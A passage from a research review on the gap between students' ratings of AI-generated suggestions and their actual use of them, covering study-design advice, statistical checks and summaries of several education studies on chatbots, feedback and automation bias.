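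The row should also show whether the student opened the suggestion. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026), nearly 1,900 university students received automated comments on their English essays. They viewed only 19,470 of the 144,790 comments generated, or 13%. Counting the rest as rejected would wrongly suggest that students had considered and dismissed them.

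A study can collect plenty of ratings and still have no record of use to compare them with. Kazemitabaar, Henley and colleagues (2024), in *CodeAid*, tested a programming assistant of the same name in a class of about 700. It ran on models that are long out of date, but its rating system is still instructive. After each answer, students had to respond to "How useful was this response?" with one to five stars before they could use CodeAid again. Its logs recorded the questions, answers and stars. But students wrote their assignments elsewhere, so the logs didn't record whether they applied an answer they had given one star.

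### Offer a real alternative and vary the default

If turning down a suggestion takes much more work than accepting it, students' use of suggestions partly reflects how much work they are willing to do. In the French study, students who turned down the suggested prompt had to write their own. A researcher who wants to know which suggestions students prefer could instead offer two ready-made ones and let students choose either with one click.

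The drawback is that ordinary AI tools don't work like this. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) note in *Think Before You Accept* that commercial writing assistants typically return a long list of revisions and offer to apply them all. Students can accept everything with one click, but to choose among the revisions they have to decide and act on each one. It makes sense to keep that default when predicting what students will do with the tool as it stands.

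The researcher can measure how much the default matters by varying it at random. The tool inserts half of the suggestions automatically, so the student has to delete any they don't want, and inserts the other half only if the student clicks. If students kept 75% of the

suggestions they disliked when the text was inserted automatically, but inserted only 40% when they had to click, the default would explain much of the apparent gap between ratings and use.

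The order of suggestions should vary as well. Tao and colleagues gave each student in a data science course eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal, four of them deliberately flawed, in the same order for everyone. The fixed order let students compare their decisions in class afterwards, but a suggestion's position could have affected how often they accepted it.

The options for refusing suggestions are worth testing before the class begins. Tao and colleagues showed one group an accept-all option like those in commercial tools, but because of a configuration error, students who chose "accept some" could not select more than one suggestion. The records from that group therefore can't show which combination those students wanted.

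### Compare rates within students

Suppose, in an invented example, that 20 students see 200 suggestions between them. They rate 120 good and use 102 of those, or 85%. They rate 80 poor and use 60 of those, or 75%. Ratings seem to make little difference. But the same totals could come from two very different kinds of student:

| | Rated good | Of these, used | Rated poor | Of these, used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
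| **4 students who use everything** | 65 | 65 (100%) | 55 | 55 (100%) |
| **The other 16 students** | 55 | 37 (67%) | 25 | 5 (20%) |
| **All 20 students** | 120 | 102 (85%) | 80 | 60 (75%) |

Four heavy users saw 30 suggestions each and accepted them all. The other sixteen students saw five each, and they used the suggestions they liked more than three times as often as those they disliked. A teacher who saw just the combined figures would think that the whole class ignored its own opinions, when four-fifths of the students didn't.

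Usage this uneven is realistic. The 300 CodeAid users who agreed to share their data asked an average of 23 questions each, but one asked 333. The 34 heaviest users must have asked at least a quarter of all the questions.

The researcher can first check the result by calculating the two rates separately for each student and plotting them. The researcher can then average the differences between each student's two rates, so that a student with 30 suggestions counts no more than one with five. In the example, the average would be about 38 points instead of 10 if the sixteen lighter users behave alike. This difference can't be calculated for students who gave only one kind of rating, and the researcher should report how many there are.

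The second check is to repeat the comparison without the students who used everything. Its result shouldn't replace the main one, because it removes students for the behaviour under study. Some of those students may also have judged each suggestion on its merits. A student who decides separately about each of eight suggestions, with an 80% chance of accepting each, will accept all eight about one time in six. With 30 suggestions, the same student would accept them all only about one time in 800, so accepting all 30 is much stronger evidence that a student accepts suggestions out of habit.

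Combining data from several students can also create a link between ratings and use that no individual student shows. Suppose one student rates 90 of 100 suggestions good and the rest poor, and uses 90% of the suggestions at each rating. Another rates 10 of 100 good and the rest poor, and uses 10% at each rating. Together they use 82% of the suggestions rated good and 18% of those rated poor.

Statistical models can make these comparisons within students, but some, such as conditional logistic regression, drop students who used all of the suggestions or none of them. A simple way to estimate the margin of error is to resample whole students many times and recalculate the gap each time. Even if the 200 suggestions were treated as independent, the ten-point difference would have a margin of error of about eleven points either way, so the combined figures wouldn't establish that ratings had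 any effect.

### Plan for missing ratings

When ratings are optional, most students skip them. Coyne and colleagues received 597 ratings, on about 3% of the comments that students viewed, and 92% of the ratings were likes. Only 259 students rated anything, and 71 of them supplied about two-thirds of the ratings. Niousha and colleagues received ratings for a larger share, about 38% of submissions.

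Requiring a rating fills most of the gaps in the data, but it can put students off and produce careless ratings. Several students said CodeAid's mandatory question was one reason they didn't use the tool. Others may have clicked any number of stars to get to the next question. Students also had to rate an answer only when they wanted to ask another question, so a student who got a bad answer and never came back never had to rate it. Many students asked CodeAid only a few questions, so missing the last rating could matter a good deal for them.

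A better compromise is to request ratings for a small random sample of suggestions and make the rating quick. Since the log covers every suggestion, the researcher can compare how often students used rated and unrated ones. If students used 80% of the suggestions they rated but only 50% of those they did not rate, the gap between ratings and use among rated suggestions would be a poor guide to the rest.

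### Check whether rating a suggestion changes its use

Students who have to rate a suggestion may look at it more carefully and become choosier about what they use. The usage data would then describe students who rate suggestions, whereas most people use AI without rating it.

Most of the evidence on whether questions change behaviour comes from health research. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which would raise use from 75% to about 77%. The effect was 0.14 among students. However, the six trials with plans registered in advance showed no effect, so the true figure may be close to zero. The same doubt applies to the larger effect Wood and colleagues found for questions about intention. These trials also mostly measured behaviour weeks or months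 later, while a student may act on a suggestion seconds after rating it.

Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested whether filling in a questionnaire about trust changes how often people agree with an AI's advice. Their 149 participants classified abstract patterns with an AI's help and filled in a short or long questionnaire before either the first or second block of tasks. Neither the timing nor the length affected how often they agreed with the AI. This is reassuring about general questionnaires, but a question about a single suggestion draws more attention to it.

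The wording of a rating question may matter more than the act of rating. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, found that asking people how confident they were changed their performance on a task, but that the effect disappeared when the question left out the word "confident". A neutral question about whether a suggestion is good therefore seems safer than one about how much the student trusts it.

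Asking students for reasons has a much bigger effect. Tao and colleagues compared 129 students and found that those who had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while those who only had to choose accepted 65%. Acceptance of sound suggestions did not fall. Requiring written reasons may be a good way to teach, but a researcher who requires them with every rating is likely to change the behaviour they are trying to measure.

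A one-click rating probably changes use much less, but researchers can check by omitting the rating question for randomly chosen students. Detecting a fall in use from 80% to 70% would take roughly 300 suggestions in each group if students decided on each suggestion independently. In practice it would take more, because a student who accepts one suggestion is likely to accept the next. Omitting the question for some of each student's suggestions would require fewer students, but a student who has just rated five suggestions may judge the sixth without being asked.

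## Where ratings and use diverge in other learning tasks

The French students chose between sending a ready-made prompt and writing their own. In other studies, students decided how much help to take from a chatbot, whether to revise a draft after getting comments on it, or whether to change a suggestion before using it. The alternative to using the help differs across these studies, so the same rate of use can mean different things.

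Unlike the French study, most of these studies also report only group averages for ratings and use, so they don't link each rating to the same student's use.

### Choosing how much help to take

In *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (2026), Li, Liu and Ye compared ways of practising for exams among 583 students in 12 analytics courses at Chinese universities. According to *The Answer Machine*, a blog post about the paper, students rated a chatbot that guided them without giving answers higher than an ordinary chatbot, but used the ordinary one 12.9% more often.

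Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. The guided one had about 200 words of extra instructions to break problems down, supply background knowledge and leave the final answer to the student. A third group had only a search engine. On a later pencil-and-paper exam, students who had practised with the guided chatbot scored 9.23 points higher than the search-engine group, while those who had practised with the ordinary one scored 4.18 points lower. If students really did pick the ordinary chatbot while believing that the guided one was better, their exam scores were much lower as a result.

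The students probably didn't choose their chatbot, though. The post describes a randomised trial with separate groups, and the exam scores are a fair test of the chatbots only if the researchers decided who got which. The blogger writes that students preferred the easier tool when "given the choice", but this seems to be an interpretation of the 12.9%, since the post describes no point at which students could switch. The post also isn't a very careful source, as it gives the researchers' names in two different forms. Li, Liu and Ye might also have rotated students between the chatbots, which would have let students compare them but not choose one.

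If the researchers assigned the chatbots, the figures don't show anyone acting against their own rating. Suppose the guided group rates its chatbot 4.5 out of 5 and uses it on 62% of problems, while the other group rates the ordinary chatbot 4.0 and uses it on 70%. The ordinary chatbot gets more use, but no student has chosen it over one they rated higher. Within each group, the students who gave the highest ratings could also be the heaviest users.

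The result also depends on what counts as use. Students with the guided chatbot spent about half a minute longer on each problem, had 1.16 more rounds of conversation per problem and asked follow-up questions at a 56.5% higher rate. If the 12.9% refers to the number of problems on which students used the chatbot, they used the ordinary one more often but the guided one more intensively. A researcher who counted messages would find more use of the guided chatbot, which students also rated higher, and so no gap between ratings and use. But counting messages may understate use of a chatbot that gives students the answer, because they may need to send only one.

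Students rated the ordinary chatbot higher than the guided one for "germane load", meaning mental effort that contributes to learning, so even the ratings didn't all favour the guided chatbot. The trial is much more informative about exam scores than about whether students use help they rate poorly. Researchers could test that more clearly by giving every student both chatbots, asking them to rate each and logging which one they opened for each problem.

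Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, studied whether students stay with the chatbot their course provides or open another one, a choice students often face. They analysed data from 132 students in an introductory Python course at a large American university, whom they had randomly assigned to one of four versions of a GPT-4o assistant. Students had one program to write and two to debug.

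The direct versions gave brief explanations but no complete solutions. The Socratic versions could only guide students with questions. One version of each kind had access to the problem and the student's code, while the other had access only to the chat. Afterwards, students rated from 1 to 5 whether the chatbot had helped them complete the tasks, and reported whether they had also used a different chatbot.

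| Version | Students | Rating for help with the tasks | Messages per problem | Used another chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Direct, sees the work** | 37 | 4.27 | 4.1 | 14% |
| **Direct, sees only the chat** | 32 | 4.16 | 4.7 | 9% |
| **Socratic, sees only the chat** | 33 | 4.12 | 11.1 | 15% |
| **Socratic, sees the work** | 30 | 3.53 | 5.1 | 23% |

For the last column, the paper reports 23% for one group, a range of 9–15% for the other three, and a total of 20 students across all four. The separate percentages can be calculated from those figures and the reported test statistic.

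The lowest-rated version also had the most students turning to another chatbot, so ratings and use agree here. The difference in ratings is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the difference in switching is not (p = 0.48). Seven of the 30 students in the lowest-rated group used another chatbot, compared with 13 of the other 102, a gap of about 11 percentage points with a margin of error of about 16. A study would need roughly 230 students per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 23% and 13%.

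Many of the other 23 students in that group presumably thought the chatbot was fine, since an average of 3.53 is above the middle of the scale. Switching may have been more common than the figures show. The researchers told students to use the assigned chatbot and left out those who didn't, so anyone who avoided it completely is missing. Students were earning extra credit for taking part, and some may not have wanted to admit that they got help elsewhere.

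Eastwood and colleagues don't report whether the students who switched were the ones who gave low ratings. They probably were, since 17 of the 20 gave inadequate guidance as a reason for switching. One described the Socratic chatbot as "super rigid".

Students sent more than twice as many messages to the Socratic chatbot that saw only the chat as to any other version, probably because it kept asking questions about code it couldn't see, so they needed more messages to make progress. The message counts alone could make this version look like the most popular.

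Li, Liu and Ye's students rated guidance above ready answers, while Eastwood's gave their lowest rating to a Socratic chatbot. The chatbots' instructions may explain some of this difference. The guided chatbot in China could supply background knowledge, whereas the Socratic ones in America could only ask questions. The comparison also differed, because even Eastwood's direct chatbots withheld complete solutions. Eastwood and colleagues cite a study by Ahmed and colleagues in which students found Socratic hints less helpful than other feedback, even when experts viewed the hints more favourably. It isn't safe to generalise about how students rate "guided" help without knowing what the guidance was.

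Low use of an AI assistant means different things depending on what the teacher built it to do. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) lists Socratic coaching in 19 classes, including a tutor that withholds final answers and a debugging partner that explains errors without writing graded code. Another 25 classes had assistants that explained course material or answered questions about matters such as deadlines. A student who never opens the deadline assistant may already know the deadlines, but one who never opens the tutor may be missing useful practice.

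In one activity in the same trial, students wrote practice problems for the final exam, and their classmates used and rated the problems. This activity would suit research on ratings and use particularly well because it could produce both a rating and a record of use for the same problem, although the ratings would come only from students who had already decided to try it.

Students' general opinions of AI also seem to be a poor guide to whether they use it at all. Contractor and Reyes asked students how generative AI affects learning in college and used a program to score the wording of each answer from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). Among students who were free to use ChatGPT in the experiment, those who scored one point higher were only four percentage points more likely to have used it, according to the logs (p = 0.647). The link with frequent use of AI for academic work during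 the semester was somewhat stronger, at about 11 percentage points, but still uncertain (p = 0.096).

This isn't strong evidence that students ignore their own opinions. The question was about college students in general, and the students answered it a week after deciding whether to use ChatGPT. Many also described both benefits and harms of AI for learning, which a single score for positive or negative wording can't capture. A student could believe that AI is bad for most people's learning and still use it to explain one difficult paragraph.

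In some studies, the amount of use doesn't show what students prefer because they don't choose it. *AI and College Student Learning* (Hao, 2025) describes a field experiment in introductory science and mathematics courses that randomly assigned 660 students to no use, brief use or engaging use of ChatGPT for a quiz. This design is good for measuring how use affects learning, but a student in the "engaging" group might have preferred to stop after one question. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Le and colleagues, 2025) analyses student conversations with ChatGPT from what appears to be the same experiment. Students in such an experiment still decide whether to rely on a particular answer, so their conversations could help to measure the gap between ratings and use if they also rated each answer.

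### Acting on feedback

Students probably neglect some of the feedback they rate highly, because agreeing with a comment is much less work than revising a draft. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) uses an unusually large dataset, covering 13,037 students who wrote 51,296 pieces of study material for their classmates, such as multiple-choice questions and flashcards. The students could get help from an AI on each draft before submitting it, and other students then scored the result.

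The platform offered a different kind of help in each of three semesters. In the first, students could request a fixed list of comments on their draft. In the second, students could chat with the AI instead. In the third, students received comments, and the platform prompted them to choose which suggestions to work on and discuss those with the AI.

| Version | Drafts | Edited after AI help | Average score from other students (out of 5) |
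| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Comments only** | 14,425 | 18.8% | 4.13 |
| **Optional chat** | 15,548 | 0.2% | 4.18 |
| **Comments, selection and chat** | 21,323 | 28.9% | 4.22 |

Even with the most successful version, students edited fewer than three in ten drafts after getting help. Alsaiari and colleagues have no student ratings of the comments, so their figures don't show whether students ignored advice they valued or advice they thought was useless. They cite earlier studies in which students often failed to act on AI feedback of reasonable quality, but those students may not have shared the researchers' opinion of the feedback.

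The selection step in the last version is a partial substitute for a rating. Students selected at least one suggestion for 63.0% of drafts but edited only 28.9%. If both percentages refer to the same set of drafts, students made no edit to more than half of the drafts for which they had selected a suggestion, even if every edit followed a selection.

Students may not have approved of every suggestion they selected. Selecting one opened a chat in which they could ask what it meant or why it mattered, and some may have selected a suggestion because they doubted it, then decided against it after the discussion. Still, these students had noticed a suggestion and considered it worth pursuing, which is more than most usage logs show. Some of them probably thought the advice was good but still did not revise the draft.

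The simpler explanation for the optional chat's 0.2% is that students hardly ever opened it. They asked for help on about 1% of drafts, or roughly 155, and edited 32 of those. That is about one in five, close to the rate for students who received comments. Students can't have rated help they never saw, so nearly all of this neglect is a problem of getting them to look at the help.

The last version's lead over the first is also less certain than the sample size suggests. When students received only comments, an edit counted if they made it immediately after reading them, but in the last version any later edit counted. Different students took part each semester, and the comments came from GPT-4o mini in the first version and a newer model, GPT-5 mini, in the last. These differences could explain some of the rise from 18.8% to 28.9%. In every version, an edit might also have been unrelated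 to the AI's suggestions.

Not acting on feedback may have been reasonable in many cases. Average scores were above 4 out of 5 in every semester, so many drafts may not have needed much work. Students with the optional chat, who almost never used it, scored slightly higher than those in the comments-only version and slightly lower than those in the last version. The differences are tiny and each version had different students, so the scores give little support to the claim that students who skipped the AI's help missed large improvements.

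Alsaiari and colleagues write that earlier research shows students clearly trust teachers' feedback more, even though AI feedback can be of similar quality. This doesn't establish that students act on teachers' comments more often. To find out, a researcher could give students the same comments, randomly assign them to be told that a teacher or an AI wrote them, ask for a rating of each comment, and compare the drafts before and after. If students rated the comments higher when told a teacher wrote them, but made the same revisions in both groups, their ratings would reflect who they thought the writer was more than how useful they found the comments.

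### Accepting a suggestion or adapting it

Students can also use part of a suggestion and change the rest. Lee and Yu (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, studied 44 students, 32 taking a master's course in instructional technology and 12 training to be teachers. The students worked on final projects with a chatbot that asked them whether they would accept or adapt its suggestions, and why. The reported standard errors suggest that Lee and Yu classed 16 students as accepting suggestions and 28 as adapting them.

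They also scored how critically students evaluated the chatbot's information, for example whether they considered its relevance and credibility. Students who accepted suggestions averaged 1.44 and those who adapted them averaged 1.61 (p = 0.649). These scores measure the students' critical thinking and are not ratings of the suggestions. They are relevant to the common assumption that students who change AI output have thought harder about it than students who take it as it is.

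A sample of 44 is too small to show whether that assumption is true. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.9 points in favour of the students who adapted suggestions to about 0.6 points in favour of those who accepted them. The scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the data are compatible with a fairly large advantage for adapting or a moderate one for accepting. With groups of this size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting only a very large difference, of at least about 0.9 standard deviations.

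Lee and Yu have better evidence in the reasons students wrote. Some students who accepted suggestions had checked that the suggestions suited the task, and some who adapted them kept the main idea and changed it to fit an audience. These reasons show that students don't always accept suggestions thoughtlessly, but not how often they do.

Students' reported satisfaction with the chatbot's responses does correspond to a rating. Students who accepted suggestions averaged 4.63, and those who adapted them averaged 4.14 (p = 0.036). Ratings and use therefore agree, since students who left the suggestions unchanged were more satisfied on average. The estimate of the difference is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.9 points. And because students reported their satisfaction after the conversation, accepting a suggestion might itself have made them feel better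 about it.

The study had little chance of finding students who used suggestions they disliked. Both groups were satisfied on average, and the chatbot had no option to reject a suggestion, though comments such as "This wouldn't work" suggest that some students would have used one. The comparison also puts each student in a single group, although students sent about five messages on average and could have accepted one suggestion and adapted the next.

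A student can think highly of a suggestion and still adapt it. One student thought that the chatbot's recommendations could improve a presentation but wanted to test them first. Anyone who counts only unchanged text as use would record this student as having rated the help highly but not used it, even though the student intended to use it.

### Changing ratings and use together

Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested two ways of influencing how students used an AI assistant built for an econometrics course at a selective university in Chile. Before the midterm exam, randomly chosen students were encouraged to use the assistant. Their reported use went up, but they didn't consider it any more valuable. Before the final exam, randomly chosen students were given guidance on how to use it for learning. They then used it more like a tutor, and their ratings of its usefulness rose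 by 0.38 standard deviations. Their exam scores rose by 0.21 standard deviations, and their chance of passing rose by 12 percentage points.

Encouragement increased students' use of the assistant without improving their ratings of it, while guidance changed both. Students in the same course used the same assistant, so differences in the software can't explain why only guidance raised ratings.

Guidance mainly changed how students used AI. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, a summary of the trial, describes students working through problems step by step when they might otherwise have asked for the answer. Guidance didn't increase overall use of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which nearly all the students were already using. A log that recorded only whether each student had used AI would probably not have shown the most important effect.

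The averages don't show whether the students who came to like the assistant more were the ones who started using it as a tutor. The guidance also covered how to use the assistant well, which could have improved students' opinion of it before they had any new experience with it. Even so, a randomised trial in which ratings, behaviour and exam scores all improve is much better evidence of a connection than a correlation between ratings and use.

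Other attempts to guide students have been less successful. Contractor and Reyes review six experiments, including Gallegos's, that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. Later test scores improved in four of them. In one of the other two, by Franco and colleagues, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but didn't raise their exam scores. Students who appear to use AI more studiously therefore don't necessarily learn more.

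Ratings and use can also be correlated because both depend on the student. Alsaiari and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which students with better feedback literacy, meaning the ability to understand and use feedback, were more likely both to find AI comments useful and to act on them. The good ratings may not have caused the revisions. These students may have been better at seeing what to do with a comment, which would make it seem more useful and also make it easier to apply.

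### Direction and strength of the evidence

The table sorts the cases by whether use exceeded, fell short of or agreed with ratings. The last column covers only what each case shows about how use relates to ratings, so a study that is weak evidence on that question can still be good evidence about learning.

| Case | Direction | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **French prompts** | Students used prompts they had rated poor | Moderate: links each rating to the same student's use, but only 63 students |
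| **Encouragement in Gallegos** | Use rose but ratings didn't | Moderate: randomised, but students reported their own use |
| **Guided chatbot in Li, Liu and Ye** | Students used the better-rated chatbot less often | Weak: they probably had no choice, and other measures of use favour it |
| **Selected suggestions in Alsaiari and colleagues** | Students often selected a suggestion but made no edit | Weak: very large, but without ratings |
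| **Guidance in Gallegos** | Ratings and tutor-style use both rose | Moderate: randomised, but compares averages |
| **Switching in Eastwood and colleagues** | The lowest-rated chatbot lost the most students | Weak: only 20 students switched |
| **Accepting or adapting in Lee and Yu** | More satisfied students accepted suggestions unchanged | Weak: 44 students and no option to reject |
| **General opinions in Contractor and Reyes** | Opinions barely predicted use | Weak: the opinions were not about a particular tool |

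Direct evidence that students use help they rate poorly still comes mainly from the French study. The evidence that they neglect help they rate highly is weaker. Thousands of students ignored AI feedback, but nobody knows what they thought of it. The clearest figure for such neglect is also from France, where students did not use 15.1% of the prompts they had rated good.

In the two small studies in which use agreed with ratings, students could easily replace or change what they didn't like. A student who disliked Eastwood's chatbot could open another one in seconds, and a student who was only partly satisfied with a suggestion in Lee and Yu's study could change the part that didn't fit. The French students had to come up with a new question themselves. Two small studies can't establish that this explains the difference, but they suggest that the size of the gap between ratings and use depends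 on how easily students can act on a low opinion.

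## Why students use suggestions they have rated poorly

Using a suggestion after rating it poor can be sensible if the student's alternatives are worse. The student may also want to avoid effort, doubt their own rating, care more about finishing than about the answer, or intend to write something better and then not do it. One student might have several of these reasons at once. Existing studies don't separate them, but each explanation predicts results that a new study could look for.

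### The poor suggestion may be the best option available

In the French study, Abdelghani and colleagues report that ChatGPT gave a high-level answer 84.4% of the time when the prompt was one they had labelled efficient, and 31.1% of the time when it was an inefficient one they had made vague on purpose. Prompts that students wrote themselves did only slightly better than the vague ones, at 38.9%.

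Students who correctly rejected an inefficient prompt gained about 8 percentage points by writing their own, while those who mistakenly rejected an efficient one lost about 45. Rejecting a prompt therefore makes sense only when a student is fairly sure it is inefficient.

The students had little reason to be sure, because their average d′ was 0.19. Suppose a student with this d′ sees equal numbers of efficient and inefficient prompts and has no general leaning towards either rating. About 46% of the prompts they rate poor will actually be efficient. If they use a prompt they have rated poor, their chance of a high-level answer is

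0.46 × 84.4% + 0.54 × 31.1% ≈ 56%

which is much better than the 38.9% for writing their own. The same calculation gives 60% for prompts they rate good. This student would do best to use every suggestion and ignore their own ratings.

Writing a new prompt becomes the better choice only when the student is more than about 85% sure that the suggestion is inefficient. For ratings with no leaning either way, that takes a d′ of about 2.1, or eleven times the average in the study:

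| Student's d′ | Share of poorly rated prompts that are efficient | Chance of a high-level answer from using one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **0.19** | 46% | 56% |
| **0.39** | 42% | 54% |
| **1.0** | 31% | 48% |
| **2.1** | 15% | 39% |
| **3.0** | 7% | 35% |

A student with a d′ of 1 could still do slightly better by rejecting only the worst suggestions. About a tenth of the inefficient prompts would look bad enough to that student to justify writing a new one, compared with practically none for a student with a d′ of 0.19.

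The 38.9% is the least reliable number in this calculation. Students chose when to write their own prompts, and they may have done so on tasks that confused them, or only when they had a good idea, so we don't know how well they would have done if they had written one every time. Judging by the usage figures, they wrote only about 57 to 91 opening prompts of their own, so chance could move the 38.9% by 10 points or more in either direction. That wouldn't change the conclusion, because students' own prompts would have to succeed more than 56% of the time to be the better choice after a poor rating.

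A bigger problem is that the paper's regression implies two different success rates for students' own prompts, about 45% from the comparison with inefficient prompts and about 69% from the comparison with efficient ones. If 69% is right, students should have written their own prompt whenever they disliked the suggestion. The simple percentages are probably more trustworthy than the regression, but we would need the raw data to be sure.

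Composing a question might also teach a student something, even if the answer is worse, because they have to work out what they don't know and what ChatGPT needs to be told. They might then write a better question next time.

The calculation also doesn't show why students used the prompts, since they had never seen these success rates. A student looking for the best option would have done even better to send the suggestion and then ask something more precise if the answer was vague. Students asked only seven follow-ups after inefficient prompts, which suggests that most of them weren't using poor prompts as a planned first attempt.

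Researchers could test this explanation by giving students some tasks on which their own prompts usually work and others on which their prompts usually fail, and telling them which is which. Students who want the best option would write their own prompts much more often when they knew that those prompts usually worked.

### Writing a prompt takes effort

Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing mental work to a tool or other aid. The French students who used a suggestion avoided composing a question, though they still had to type it.

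The follow-up questions are weak evidence that effort mattered. Eleven of the 22 came after prompts students had written themselves, although students wrote their own for at most a quarter of the tasks. They followed up on at least 12% of their own prompts and about 4% of the suggested ones. Worse answers can't explain the difference, because the inefficient suggestions produced the worst answers and students followed up on only about 5% of those. A simpler explanation is that some students were willing to do more work than others. But only 14 students asked follow-ups, so a few keen ones could account for the whole difference.

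KQED's *'Metacognitive Laziness'*, a news report, describes a laboratory experiment in which 117 Chinese students wrote and revised an essay in English with help from ChatGPT, a human writing coach or a set of checklists, or with no help. The ChatGPT group improved their essays the most but learned no more about the topic than the others. They spent less time evaluating their essays and tended to paste in ChatGPT's text, even though the researchers had instructed the chatbot not to write for them. Students with a human coach also consulted the reading materials less, so some of this offloading probably happens whenever help is available.

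These students seem to have skipped the evaluation. The French students had to evaluate each prompt before using it, so their behaviour is harder to explain as a failure to stop and think. Avoiding effort explains it only if they had formed an opinion and found that opinion too much trouble to act on.

Students may also use a suggestion because it is the default. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, come close to testing this. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer, and some had access to an AI that was nearly always wrong. People who had to request the AI's advice declined to answer 2% of questions, compared with 32% for people without AI. In a later experiment, where the advice appeared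 automatically, the figures were 1% and 35%.

Showing the advice by default therefore made almost no difference, but it had little room to make one, because participants who had to ask for the advice did so on an average of 5.27 of the six questions, and a figure of 2% can't fall much further. Defaults could matter more where people are less eager for help.

A better test would give students an easy alternative that is no better than what they would write themselves. Researchers could collect prompts from classmates of similar ability and let each student swap a suggestion for one with a single click. Many would swap if they use disliked suggestions to save effort, but most would keep the suggestion if they use it because they expect their own prompts to be worse, since a classmate's prompt is likely to be as bad as their own.

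### Students may doubt their own judgement

A student who ticks "not good" might be only slightly more sure than not that the suggestion is poor. They may also assume that whoever supplied the prompt knew what they were doing, which in the French study would mean deferring to the researchers in the room. A similar tendency with AI suggestions is automation bias, which Tao and colleagues describe as over-relying on automated recommendations and accepting them without enough checking.

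People give in to a chatbot more readily when they are unsure. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of these with a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. Participants' odds of giving in fell by about a quarter for every 10 points of extra confidence in their original answer.

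In one experiment, participants never found out whether the chatbot was right. A chatbot that had argued for the wrong answer in all four earlier conversations still persuaded them 89% of the time in the fifth, compared with 90% for one that had always been right. Participants had been very unsure about the fifth question. When the researchers chose questions that participants had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, the chatbot with the bad record persuaded them 48% of the time and the one with the good record 38%, a difference that could easily have been chance.

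Participants' ratings showed a little more awareness of the chatbots' reliability than their behaviour did. In the experiment with unsure participants, they reported that the reliable chatbot had been wrong less often than the unreliable one, yet they followed both equally. This only loosely resembles the French result, because participants rated the chatbot as a whole after all the conversations, so following its advice could have affected the rating. Their awareness was also rather muddled, since they thought a chatbot that was always wrong was less likely to be mistaken than one that was right half the time.

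Participants in that experiment who gave in usually changed their minds, and their confidence moved about 45 points towards the chatbot's answer. Similarly, in the film experiments, access to AI advice raised average confidence from 30 to 76 when no money was at stake, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. These people didn't knowingly use an answer they thought was poor. A French student who rated a prompt poor might also have changed their mind before sending it. Asking students to rate the prompt again when they send it would show how often this happens.

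The French prompts also came without any argument in their favour. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single line stating the chatbot's answer, that line persuaded participants 17% of the time, compared with 42% for the conversation. Students may defer less to a printed question than to a chatbot that can argue for its answer.

General trust in AI seems to matter too, though the evidence is less clear. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. They found that it was more common among people who trusted AI more, but also among people who enjoy effortful thinking less (those with a low "need for cognition"). The second result fits the effort explanation just as well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of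 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so self-reported reliance accounts for about 18% of the variation. It also reports negative correlations within the separate experimental groups, which are hard to reconcile with the overall figure.

Nobody has shown whether students defer more to an AI than to a teacher. Jones and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human persuaders, but those humans were other participants, who were assigned answers to argue for on subjects they often didn't understand.

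Researchers could test deference directly by showing students identical prompts and telling them that a teacher, a chatbot or a classmate had supplied them. To keep this honest, all three would need to approve the prompts beforehand. If students who rate a prompt poor use it much more often when they are told it came from a teacher, effort can't be the reason, because the prompt is the same length and equally easy to copy in each case.

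### Students may want something other than a good answer

The French students rated whether a prompt would help them explore the task. A student who wanted to get through six tasks in an hour could honestly answer no and still use the prompt, because it would get them to the next task.

University students describe this sort of choice openly. In an article on the higher-education site Wonkhe about a 2026 survey of 1,055 UK students and accompanying focus groups, Dickinson and Marshall compare two students who used AI for assessed work. A maths student with an exam coming said, "I do need to actually study and do my own assignment". A computing student whose module had only coursework had let AI structure a whole assignment on "autopilot", and admitted that it hadn't gone well.

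That comparison involves different people and different subjects, but one biomedical science student described both situations. Before an exam, this student asks AI to explain the material, argues with it and has it set quizzes. For coursework, the student said, "I just want it to help me get the thing finished". These are a few students' accounts of their own habits, and teachers may set exams on material that students would study more carefully anyway. Still, they show how the same person could use a tool very differently without changing their opinion of it.

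Interviews by Hong (2026), in *When AI Output Becomes "Good Enough"*, suggest that students' threshold for accepting AI output also depends on the task. Students doing quick summaries or coding tended to settle for an answer that looked usable, while those doing research or complex writing were more likely to question and check it. Students may also value privacy. One graduate student interviewed by Pal and colleagues used AI despite its mistakes because they could check things "without anyone judging me", but admitted to using it more than they probably should.

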